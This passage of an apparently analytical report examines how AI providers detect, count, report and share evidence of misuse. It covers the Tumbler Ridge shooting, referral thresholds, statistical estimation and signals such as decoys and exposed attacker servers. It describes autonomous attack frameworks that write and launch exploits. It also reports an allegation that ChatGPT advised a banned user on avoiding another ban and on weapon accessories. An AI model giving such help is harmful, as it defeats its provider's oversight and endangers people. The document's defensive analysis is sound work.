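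Privacy law complicates sharing because the details that best connect accounts, such as email addresses and payment records, are personal data. European law may permit a company to share them to prevent fraud or protect a network, but the company must show that the sharing is necessary and proportionate. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when certain online services can hand over the contents of messages, with an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. How the Act applies to chatbots is uncertain.

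Companies can make sharing information about suspects less intrusive by exchanging hashes, which are codes computed from the data. If two companies hash their suspects' email addresses in the same way, they can find matches without sending each other readable lists. But hashes offer limited protection, because someone who already has a long list of addresses can hash them all and look for the same codes.

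Competition law is meant to stop rivals from colluding. If several developers agreed to refuse the same customer, the customer might accuse them of a boycott, and meetings about threats could turn into discussions of prices or release dates. American competition authorities said in 2014 that sharing cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns if the sharing was properly designed. A 2015 law added protection from lawsuits, but it covers cyber threats rather than fraud or violence, and Congress let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025. Developers can lower the legal risk by sharing evidence and letting each company decide for itself whether to ban the user. Separate decisions also give a wrongly accused user more than one chance of a fair hearing.

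### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, described how the company handled the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the user's account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not refer it, because the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Mother Jones (2026) reports that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence, and that a group of staff debated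 telling the police before company leaders decided against it.

British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the reviewers had concluded there was a credible risk and recommended a referral, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. OpenAI had not yet responded to the complaint when the article appeared. OpenAI's privacy policy let the company decide whether to give information to the authorities to protect the public.

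OpenAI was cautious about referring users to the police because, as it explains in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns. Its conduct after the attack is harder to defend. TVN24's *OpenAI nie powiadomiło policji. Teraz rząd szykuje kroki prawne*, a Polish news report, reports that OpenAI had a prearranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the attack and didn't mention its concerns. It asked for a police contact only the following day.

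The ban had not kept Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT either. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for detecting returning offenders had missed. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) relays a claim from a Mother Jones investigation that ChatGPT gave her tips for avoiding another ban. In November, Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, covered another allegation, that the chatbot had advised her on 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. The public can't easily check these claims. OpenAI gave the records to the police, but Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that it refused to give them to the province.

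O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI with difficult cases, and that the company can refer someone to the police even if they haven't mentioned a target, a method and a time. She said OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. The company also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police and improve its detection of banned users who return. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police.

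OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published a few days after the apology, still describes the test as an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. It isn't obvious how an attack eight months away could count as imminent. If OpenAI would refer the same account now, it must be applying the test more loosely than its wording suggests. O'Leary also dated the work on the new criteria to several months before her letter, but she didn't mention any plan to apply them to accounts OpenAI had already banned. A provider that lowers its threshold could recheck its recent bans for violence, which would take far less work than screening new conversations.

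### Early warning and false accusation

Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny* reports that police had already taken guns from the home and later returned them, and that they knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health problems. Police might have dismissed another warning. But a referral would have told them about the violent scenarios OpenAI had seen, which were more alarming in combination with the guns than either was alone.

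An invented example shows how a lower threshold would lead to more mistaken referrals. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and 20 belong to people who will go on to commit serious violence. A strict rule refers 30% of those 20 people and 1% of everyone else. A looser rule refers 60% and 5%.

| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous people referred | 6 | 12 |
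| Harmless people referred | About 100 | About 500 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 6% | 2% |

Under the looser rule, six more dangerous people are reported to the police, along with about 400 more harmless ones, or roughly 67 mistaken referrals for each extra correct one. If police can stop one attack in three when warned, the change prevents two attacks a year, with about 200 mistaken referrals for each attack prevented.

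Many people would accept referring that many harmless people if a referral led to a polite conversation, but few would if it led to an armed raid. The police response therefore matters as much as the provider's threshold. Police can also narrow the list with information the provider lacks. Suppose dangerous people are ten times as likely as harmless people to have had guns removed from their homes by police. Such a record would raise the chance that someone referred under the looser rule is dangerous from about 2% to 19%. This assumes that the record and the provider's judgement are independent among dangerous people and among harmless people. Police could look into those cases first and respond more gently to the others.

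OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but didn't disclose how many led to arrests or turned out to be mistaken. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. If the reports include those numbers, outsiders could begin to judge whether OpenAI's threshold for making a referral is reasonable.

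Rijo describes a news report, based on BBC coverage, about one of the cases OpenAI cited. A Brazilian farmer was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI supplied only his side of the conversation. The referral may have saved the child's life, or it may have led to the detention of an innocent man. Either way, investigators should have the chatbot's replies, because they may show whether the user was planning something, writing fiction or answering a leading question.

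Reports are much easier to judge when the content itself is illegal, because a reviewer can recognise an illegal image but has to predict whether a violent conversation will lead to an attack. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, several hundred times the rate of its referrals for violence. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer quoted in The Straits Times, warns against letting AI companies become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". Fear of a police visit could also deter people from confiding in a chatbot that might have persuaded them to get help.

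### What to publish

A public report reaches victims the provider couldn't identify and lets other researchers check the provider's conclusions. But it also shows attackers how investigators caught the people responsible. If a provider revealed that it had linked two accounts through a shared payment card, the next group would know to use separate cards.

Indicators of compromise are fairly safe to publish, because the attackers already know their own server addresses. But the indicators go out of date quickly, especially when a group like GTG-20006 can rebuild its malware automatically. A description of the group's behaviour stays useful for longer, both to defenders and to imitators. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that the method it had described in the GTG-1002 case had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Publicity may have contributed, though anyone could already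 download tools that automate much of the same process.

Providers can avoid some of this difficulty by giving different readers different amounts of detail. They can send the indicators to potential victims and security firms immediately, then publish a report that describes the method but leaves out the prompts and code. They can also keep their detection methods private while letting an independent investigator examine the evidence. This would have answered much of the criticism of the GTG-1002 report without telling attackers how Anthropic had found the group.

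## Estimating how much misuse there is

Threat reports describe single operations in detail, but a government deciding how many fraud investigators to hire needs to know how many operations there are, as does anyone estimating a model's marginal risk. Providers' counts of banned accounts are an unreliable guide because they can rise while misuse falls.

### Why bans don't measure misuse

Bans can increase even when the number of malicious accounts doesn't. Suppose a provider correctly bans 1,000 malicious accounts in the first half of a year and 1,500 in the second, a 50% increase. If its detectors caught 20% of malicious accounts in the first half and 30% in the second, there were 5,000 malicious accounts in each half. If the service also grew from 50 million accounts to 100 million, the malicious share fell from 10 in every 100,000 accounts to 5.

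Detectors mostly find the kinds of misuse they were built to look for. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and demand money, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. In response, Anthropic started work on a classifier for that kind of attack. Once it is running, Anthropic will find more of these attacks even if the number of attacks hasn't risen. Tips have a similar effect. Anthropic followed up public reports and information from partners to find many accounts belonging to North Koreans who had obtained remote jobs fraudulently, so its count depended partly on what others had noticed.

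Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's report covers sophisticated cases that its team investigated deeply, and suggests that they probably reflect patterns across all the leading models. The methods may well be similar across models, but a collection of sophisticated cases can't show how common sophisticated misuse is. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. That rate, about two a month, may depend as much on how many investigations OpenAI could finish as on how many networks there were.

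Adding up the companies' totals would count some groups twice. OpenAI found that threat actors were increasingly using several models, and noted that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed was linked to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

Even a ratio within one service depends on what the company can recognise. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it for scams. Someone checking a suspicious message usually says so, but a scammer has reason to hide their purpose. If OpenAI recognised all of the checking but only a third of the scamming, the two uses would be equally common at the upper end of that estimate.

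### A year of banned accounts

In June 2026, Anthropic published a broader analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than that, but the researchers chose those with enough detail to show which techniques the users wanted help with.

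The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. ATT&CK groups techniques by tactic, the attacker's aim at each stage, such as getting into a network or hiding from security software. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

Most of the 832 users wanted help preparing an attack. In all, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, and about 65% used it to disguise files or code to get past security tools. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to spread from one computer to others inside a network (lateral movement). During the year, the use of AI to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the least skilled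 users sought help with about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled with about 20, so the number of techniques is a poor measure of an attacker's skill.

The researchers also scored each account for risk, and rated 33% of the actors medium risk or higher in the first half-year and 56% in the second. If each half had about the same number of accounts, the margin of error on that 23-point increase would be roughly 7 points either way, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

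Better detection is a more serious possibility, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it may have contributed. Shortly before the study's midpoint, in August 2025, Anthropic announced its work on the extortion classifier, which targeted the kind of hands-on attack that tends to score highly. If attackers hadn't changed at all, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones, to produce the whole rise. For example, it could have gone from catching 20% of the riskier accounts to 50%, with no change in its catch rate for low-risk ones. That would be a large improvement for six months, so some of the rise is probably real, but we would need the actual catch rates to estimate how much.

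The choice of accounts could have had a similar effect. An intrusion that lasts for days leaves much more to describe than a single request for malware, so if investigators began keeping fuller records of intrusions, more intrusions would have qualified for the study.

The increase was mostly in the medium category. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of computer break-ins, includes an analysis of 793 accounts from the first 11 months of the same project. Fewer than 1% were rated high or critical. The study is therefore evidence that more of the attackers Anthropic caught had moved from low to medium risk, not that many extremely dangerous attackers had appeared.

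### How the risk score works

Anthropic calls its score the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It runs from 0 to 100 and adds up three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical skill, attempts to evade detection, other intelligence about the actor |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and whether the user's interface makes automation easy |
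| Impact | 0–30 | Classifier scores, and investigators' view of the actual or possible consequences |

Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues wanted to identify cases that deserve attention, including those where one part is missing or unknown. For instance, someone may have written working malware without yet using it on anyone. Multiplying would score that person zero, although a provider would want to know about them. The researchers' other example is a beginner who accidentally produces a dangerous exploit while experimenting. This isn't malicious use, because the user has no harmful intent, but it shows that the model needs better safeguards.

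Because ARiES adds its parts, very different cases can get the same score. Suppose one account gets 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, while another gets 20 for each. Both score 60. If an analyst instead expressed each part as a fraction of its maximum and multiplied them, the first account would score 0 and the second about 0.22. The researchers accept this tradeoff and say that ARiES doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Adding up all 832 scores also wouldn't measure total harm, because an account that scores 80 isn't necessarily twice as harmful as one that scores 40.

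The score also depends on Anthropic's own tools. Claude grades the user's technical skill, and the company's classifiers supply part of the impact score, so changing a classifier could change the score for identical behaviour. When the researchers removed technical skill from the score, the ranking of accounts hardly changed, and the top six stayed in the same order. This suggests that the ranking depends little on Claude's skill grades, but the check didn't test the effect of the classifiers.

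A modest change in scores could also produce a large change in the share of accounts rated medium or higher. That share passed one half during the year, so the boundary for medium must lie near the middle of the scores, where many accounts are close to it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of about 6 points would increase the share from 33% to 56%.

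### Estimating the cases nobody found

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count directly. They catch, tag and release some animals, then later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have tags, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population. Software engineers have used the same idea to estimate how many faults remain in a large program. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses a version in which two inspectors examine the same products and compare the defects they found.

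Two teams of investigators could do this with misuse. Suppose they separately search the same month of a provider's records. One finds 200 malicious operations, the other finds 150, and 60 are on both lists. The second team found 30% of the first team's cases. If it also found 30% of all the cases, the total is:

total ≈ (200 × 150) ÷ 60 = 500

Together the teams found 290 different operations, counting once the 60 that both teams found. About 210 remain unseen. Chance alone makes the estimated total uncertain by about 80 in either direction.

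The method assumes that each team is as likely to find one operation as any other, and that a case found by one team is no more likely to be found by the other. Neither assumption is safe here, because some attackers are careless and both teams will tend to catch them. Suppose there are 1,000 operations, 400 careless and 600 careful. The first team finds 180 careless and 20 careful ones, and the second finds 130 careless and 20 careful ones. Even if the teams worked independently on each kind, they would have about 59 cases in common, nearly all of them careless. The formula would again give a total of about 500, half the true number.

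The estimate is also too low if the teams share leads. If 100 cases were on both lists, the formula would give 300 operations, leaving only 50 unseen. But the estimate can be too high if the teams specialise. If one team reads Russian and the other reads Chinese, they may have only 20 cases in common, which would give 1,500. It is also too high if the first team bans the accounts it finds before the second team has looked, so both should search the same stored records before anyone acts.

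Researchers who study hidden populations have dealt with these problems for decades. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020), which develops estimates for surveys that aren't independent, cites earlier counts of heroin users and cannabis growers. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) allows both for links between lists and for people who are harder to find. It applies its model to illness after the 9/11 attacks and the Gulf War, and estimates that more cases had gone uncounted than previous studies suggested. Other researchers have used several lists to estimate the number of trafficking victims. An AI provider could get a third list from a security firm, but it would first have to work out which of the firm's cases matched its own. Even with more lists, the estimate would miss attackers whom none of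 the investigators had any chance of finding.

### Planted accounts and random samples

A provider can measure its catch rate more directly by planting test accounts that behave like attackers and counting how many its systems catch. It can then estimate the number of malicious accounts from its bans:

malicious accounts ≈ accounts banned × share of bans that are correct ÷ catch rate

Suppose the provider catches 40 of 100 planted accounts, and 90% of its 1,000 bans are correct. The estimated number of malicious accounts is then 1,000 × 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2,250. With only 100 planted accounts, the true catch rate could reasonably be anywhere from 31% to 50%, so the number of malicious accounts could be from about 1,800 to 2,900.

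The people who design test accounts will imitate methods they already know, and the detectors probably catch those more often than unfamiliar ones. This would make the measured catch rate too high and the estimate of misuse too low. Outside testers who don't know how the detectors work could reduce the problem. The provider also shouldn't tell its investigators which accounts are tests.

A provider could instead have reviewers read a random sample of all conversations, including those no detector had flagged. But if only one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, as in the earlier screening example, they would have to read 100,000 to expect to find one. If they found none in that many, they could conclude only that the rate was probably below 3 in 100,000. The provider can get a more precise estimate from the same amount of reading by sampling suspicious conversations more heavily and giving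 each of them less weight in the total. Even so, this approach is better suited to measuring common misuse, such as fraud, than a few attempts at making a weapon.

### Evidence from victims

Victims can report crimes that no AI provider noticed. A survey of randomly chosen people or companies can also count crimes that nobody reported to the police. But victims rarely know whether an attacker used AI, since a person could have written the same persuasive email.

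Many published figures also come from known victims. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* describes an IBM study of 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) reports that AI-driven attacks had increased by 56% since its previous study. Because every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, the figure can't show whether breaches became more common. It also depends on how well anyone could tell that AI was involved. IBM sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

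Verizon has much more data, covering over 31,000 security incidents, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Its contributors include police forces, insurers and forensic firms. A breach enters the data only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it, and a contributor had access to a detailed enough record. Verizon therefore warns readers not to treat its percentages as their own chance of being attacked. The number of breaches was a record, but Verizon had also recruited more contributors and collected more data in bulk, so the total doesn't establish that breaches increased.

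Changing a category can also create a trend. In Verizon's data, the share of breaches that began with stolen passwords or similar credentials fell from 22% to 13%. But Verizon had begun to count pretexting (using an invented story to win the victim's trust) as a separate way in. Without that change, the share would have been 16%.

Verizon's data are most useful for checking what providers report. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network in Anthropic's data, but about 16% of breaches in Verizon's, the same as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. That is plausible, but if total breaches grew, a steady share would still mean more phishing breaches, and its data leave out fraud against private individuals.

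Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) found that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a software vulnerability, whether or not the attacker used AI. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) wrongly attributes that 31% to AI-assisted attacks in its headline.

Incident databases collect individual cases, often from news reports. They can alert people to a new kind of harm and preserve details that a statistical survey would lose. But they contain mostly what journalists consider newsworthy, so they probably include far more deepfakes of politicians than small thefts from pensioners. A sudden increase in entries may mean only that reporters have become more interested in AI.

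### Comparing the 2025 and 2026 reports

In October 2025, OpenAI concluded that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods, and it found no evidence of new tactics in the cyber operations it had disrupted. It said its models had refused openly malicious requests. The attackers mostly asked for help that could have been innocent, such as translation or debugging. In 2026, Guru and colleagues warned that attackers were building systems in which AI carried out several stages of an attack by itself.

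Some of this contrast reflects differences between the companies rather than a change in attackers over less than a year. Anthropic had already described AI making tactical and strategic decisions in the extortion case, two months before OpenAI's report. The companies' products may explain part of this difference, since 80% of the actors in the 832-account study misused Claude Code, which can run commands itself.

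The two companies' findings are also more compatible than they look. Verizon compared the techniques in Anthropic's data with a list of known hacking tools. The median technique was already used by 55 known malicious programs, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by one or none. Attackers were still mostly using old techniques, as OpenAI had found, even if AI was doing more of the work.

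However, this comparison would have missed a completely new technique, because ATT&CK includes only those its editors have catalogued. It also has no entry for an AI that links the stages of an attack. A researcher who looked only at the techniques would have missed what made the espionage group GTG-1002 unusual. The group got the maximum ARiES score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors in the study.

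### What would establish a trend

To show that misuse is increasing, a provider would have to measure it the same way in each period. It would count operations rather than accounts, since one group may open hundreds of accounts, and publish the number of active users so that readers could calculate a rate. It would also repeat the planted-account test in each period. If the catch rate stayed at 40% while correct bans doubled, better detection would not be a good explanation for the increase.

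A provider should replace a detector when it has a better one, even though the change disrupts its statistics. To keep counts comparable, it could run the old and new detectors together for a few months. If the old one finds 100 cases a month and the new one finds 150, analysts can divide later counts by 1.5 to compare them with earlier ones. This works only while the ratio stays about the same, so the provider would have to repeat the comparison from time to time. Running the new detector on old conversations would be simpler, but a provider that deletes most records after 30 days can't do that.

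To measure a trend in severity, like the one Anthropic reported, reviewers should score accounts from both periods without knowing which period each came from. Anthropic could also report how much the medium-risk share rose among accounts that its March 2025 detectors would have caught. If the share rose nearly as much in that group as it did overall, better detection would explain little of the change.

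A similar increase at several providers would be even more convincing, especially if victims also reported more attacks of the same kind. A decrease would be harder to interpret, because attackers might have given up or might have moved to open-weight models.

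## Detecting misuse that no model provider can see

An attacker who switches to an open-weight model stops appearing in any provider's records. Attackers are almost as hard to see when they use a key stolen from a paying customer, buy access from a reseller, or choose a host that doesn't look for misuse. But their attacks still have to pass through computers and companies that belong to other people, some of whom keep records.

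| Where to look | Signal | Who holds it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' networks | Bursts of requests at machine speed | The victim, its security firm | Slow intruders, networks without logs |
| Decoys | Any contact at all | Whoever runs the decoy | Attackers who pick their targets carefully |
| Malware that calls a model | Unexpected requests to an AI service | The victim, malware analysts, the AI service | Malware that calls the attacker's own model |
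| Exposed attacker servers | Tools, instructions, stolen data | Researchers who scan the internet | Attackers who lock their servers |
| Cloud companies' customer records | Identity, payment, sudden demand for AI | The cloud company | Private hardware, stolen accounts |
| Provenance marks | A hidden mark or signed record of origin | Developers, online platforms | Media from tools that add no mark |
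| DNA orders | Sequences that resemble dangerous ones | DNA suppliers | Suppliers that don't screen |
| Disease surveillance | Unusual illness | Hospitals, laboratories, health agencies | The cause, and the earliest cases |

Most of these signals reveal an attack without showing whether the attacker used AI. That is enough for a victim, who has to stop the intruder either way, but it makes AI's contribution hard to estimate.

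### Victims' networks

In July 2026, a developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX, an open-source program for testing an organisation's defences. ARTEX contains no model, so the operator connects one and sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) covers real attackers' use of such frameworks. Google has confirmed that attackers ran two other frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, against live targets, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. By November, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure (Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026)).

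These frameworks are fast and noisy. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding that ARTEX does not conceal its activity by default. Its rapid retries and sudden jumps between attack stages stand out in a victim's logs. In one run, a group aligned with the Chinese state failed to sign in to Microsoft 365 more than 151,000 times, at up to 2,900 failures a minute.

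A company could still overlook this if it counted failures separately for each account. The group was password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. If it tried 50,000 accounts, each would show about three failures, no more than a forgetful employee might cause. A count across the whole company would reveal the attack within seconds.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google also found identifiers and traces in the frameworks' code that defenders can recognise, and that it has written detection rules for ARTEX. Like other indicators of compromise, the traces will probably go out of date quickly. The security company Infrawatch has already counted more than 130 variants of ARTEX (Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*). In two other campaigns,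 Trend Micro found AI agents writing new hacking tools during the attack, which helps them get past products that search for known tools. The agents' behaviour is harder to disguise, but an operator could tell them to slow down. Google and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expect later frameworks to be harder to detect.

Mistakes in an attack sometimes reveal that a language model was used. Techzine's *Attackers exploit LLMs to gain admin rights in AWS* describes an intruder who gained full control of a company's cloud account in under ten minutes in November 2025. The intruder tried to enter accounts that didn't belong to the company, and one script referred to a code repository that didn't exist. The security firm Sysdig took these as signs that a language model had generated the attack. They are reasonable clues, but people make such errors too, and better models will make fewer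 of them.

### Decoys

A decoy, or honeypot, is a system that looks worth attacking but has no real use. Honest employees have no reason to open one, so nearly every contact deserves investigation. Decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem that fills a provider's review queue with innocent conversations.

Decoys also work best against fast, indiscriminate intruders. Suppose 5 of the 250 machines on a company's network are decoys, and an intruder who can't tell the difference tries machines at random.

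| Machines the intruder tries | Chance of touching a decoy |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 10% |
| 50 | About 68% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% |

A patient spy who already knows which mailbox to steal will probably avoid detection, while an agent that probes everything it finds will almost certainly reveal itself.

Amazon runs a worldwide network of decoys called MadPot. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. One agent can make thousands of attempts, so this doesn't mean there were nine times as many attackers. The median time before a new decoy drew such an attack fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026.

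One decoy offered tools for obtaining cloud passwords. A visitor correctly used one of them 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions, then performed 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error, pausing longest when it changed strategy. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* reports that Amazon concluded, with only moderate confidence, that the visitor was an AI agent. Amazon reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools, and that a fixed script could have matched the speed but couldn't have used tools it had never seen.

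In October 2026, decoys let Amazon see nearly what a model provider would see. Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that agents running on ARTEX, looking for model access to steal, sent requests to MadPot decoys posing as services for reaching language models. The requests included the agents' operating memory, a record of the campaigns they were working on. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* adds that the records named hundreds of targets. Amazon warned potentially affected customers but stressed that the attackers had not necessarily breached every listed target.

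MadPot also recorded an attempt to exploit the php2shell flaws on 17 October, four days before their public disclosure. A decoy can therefore warn defenders that an undisclosed flaw has leaked, though a single attempt doesn't show how many people know about it.

### Malware that calls a model

In November 2025, Google reported the first malware it had seen that called a language model while running. Two of these programs, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, could request new code instead of containing all of it from the start. In February 2026, Google reported that another program, HONESTCUE, used the API for Google's Gemini model to generate code for the next stage of an attack.

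Malware that queries a remote AI model sends each request over the network, where a monitor can notice it. A request from a print server is more suspicious than one from an accountant's laptop, because a print server has no obvious reason to contact a chatbot. If the malware uses a commercial service, it also needs an API key. An analyst who finds the key can report it to the provider, which can then cancel it and regain some view of the attacker by searching its records for other infected machines.

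None of this helps much if the malware calls a model on the attacker's own server. The victim may see only an encrypted connection to an unfamiliar address, which ordinary malware also produces.

### Servers that attackers leave exposed

Some of Google's evidence in November came from an attacker's mistake, a server left open to the internet. It held a framework called exploit_agent, which was connected to several commercial models and to others running locally. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes how the framework compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, looked for the flaw that the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. This automated the patch-gap attack that researchers had demonstrated on Firefox.

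Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers fully automate finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop". The server also held stolen data, along with scripts for guessing passwords, keeping access to websites and removing rival attackers' tools. Judging by the victims' data, the attackers seem to have been particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education sites.

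NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google didn't establish that an exploit written by the framework had led to any of the thefts. Google also didn't publish a count of successful intrusions or say who was responsible. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, but Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* rightly treats them as poor evidence of the operator's origin. One comment described the set-up as a "pilot", so Google may have found an experiment rather than a mature operation.

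About two weeks earlier, a researcher in the same Google group had said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The two statements are easier to reconcile if exploit_agent automated the break-in but not everything that followed. Google still said sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks were three to six months away.

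Researchers can also scan the internet for attackers' control panels. The scanning company Censys found 1,465 exposed ARTEX consoles in early November (Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*). This is a poor estimate of the number of attackers, partly because about 650 of the consoles were in two blocks of identically configured machines that may have had very few operators. Legitimate security testers also use ARTEX, and careful criminals hide their consoles.

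An open database is more informative than a console's address. Check Point, another security company, found ten open databases, and IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes their contents. In a campaign against cryptocurrency businesses, the operator set 292 objectives and the agents exchanged 400,791 messages without further instructions. The agents found serious flaws but earned nothing, partly because they sometimes mistook a successful reply from a website for a successful theft. A victim's logs would have recorded the break-in attempts but not whether the campaign made money.

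AI coding tools leave similar evidence. Cisco Talos' *keep going bro youve got this* explains that programs such as Claude Code store logs of the user's prompts on the computer they run on. Investigators who obtain that computer can read what the attacker asked for, even if the model's provider kept no copy.

### Cloud customers and resold access

When somebody runs an open-weight model on rented computers, the cloud company has a name, a payment method and a record of the hardware. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained very large models.

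Such rules are better suited to catching large training runs than misuse of a finished model. One ARTEX intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens, according to iTnews. Google found stolen model access on sale for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. At those prices, the intrusion's input tokens would cost between $140 and $35,000. A $140 bill is trivial for a cloud company, and thousands of honest start-ups spend far more. A customer's identity becomes useful mainly after a victim has traced an attack to a rented machine.

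Identity checks also fail when an attacker takes over someone else's account, because the customer on file is real. In an intrusion that Google described to SecurityBrief US, an attacker got into a company's cloud account, switched on AI services and requested more graphics hardware. The sudden request is the warning sign, and the cloud company can phone the customer about it.

The victim's bill can also reveal misuse. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million in the worst cases. At $100,000 a day, the thief spends about $70 a minute, so an alert set at $1,000 would go off within 15 minutes. The alert would miss a thief who kept spending close to the victim's normal level.

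Thieves also resell stolen AI access through underground shops, which Google calls "LLM Mixers". Pillar Security's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026 and led researchers to one of these shops, silver.inc. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that silver.inc sold access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40 to 60%.

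Reselling stolen keys interferes with the account reviews that providers rely on. If fifty buyers share a stolen key, the provider sees unrelated requests under an innocent company's name. Cancelling the key stops all fifty for a while but identifies none of them. The reseller may know more about the buyers. For example, silver.inc accepted PayPal as well as cryptocurrency, so police who obtained its payment records might be able to find some of its customers.

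### Marks on images and video

A provenance mark records where a piece of media came from. It can be a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the content that software can detect, or a signed record attached to the file. Google's watermark, SynthID, helped expose a suspected North Korean group that approached cryptocurrency firms through fake recruiters. The recruiters' profile photographs carried the watermark, which confirmed that the images were AI-generated.

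The mark was informative because a real recruiter would normally use a real photograph. It would mean very little on an advertisement or a joke, since most people who generate images have no harmful purpose. The absence of a mark means even less, because someone running an open-weight image generator can leave the watermark out, and taking a screenshot may remove a signed record.

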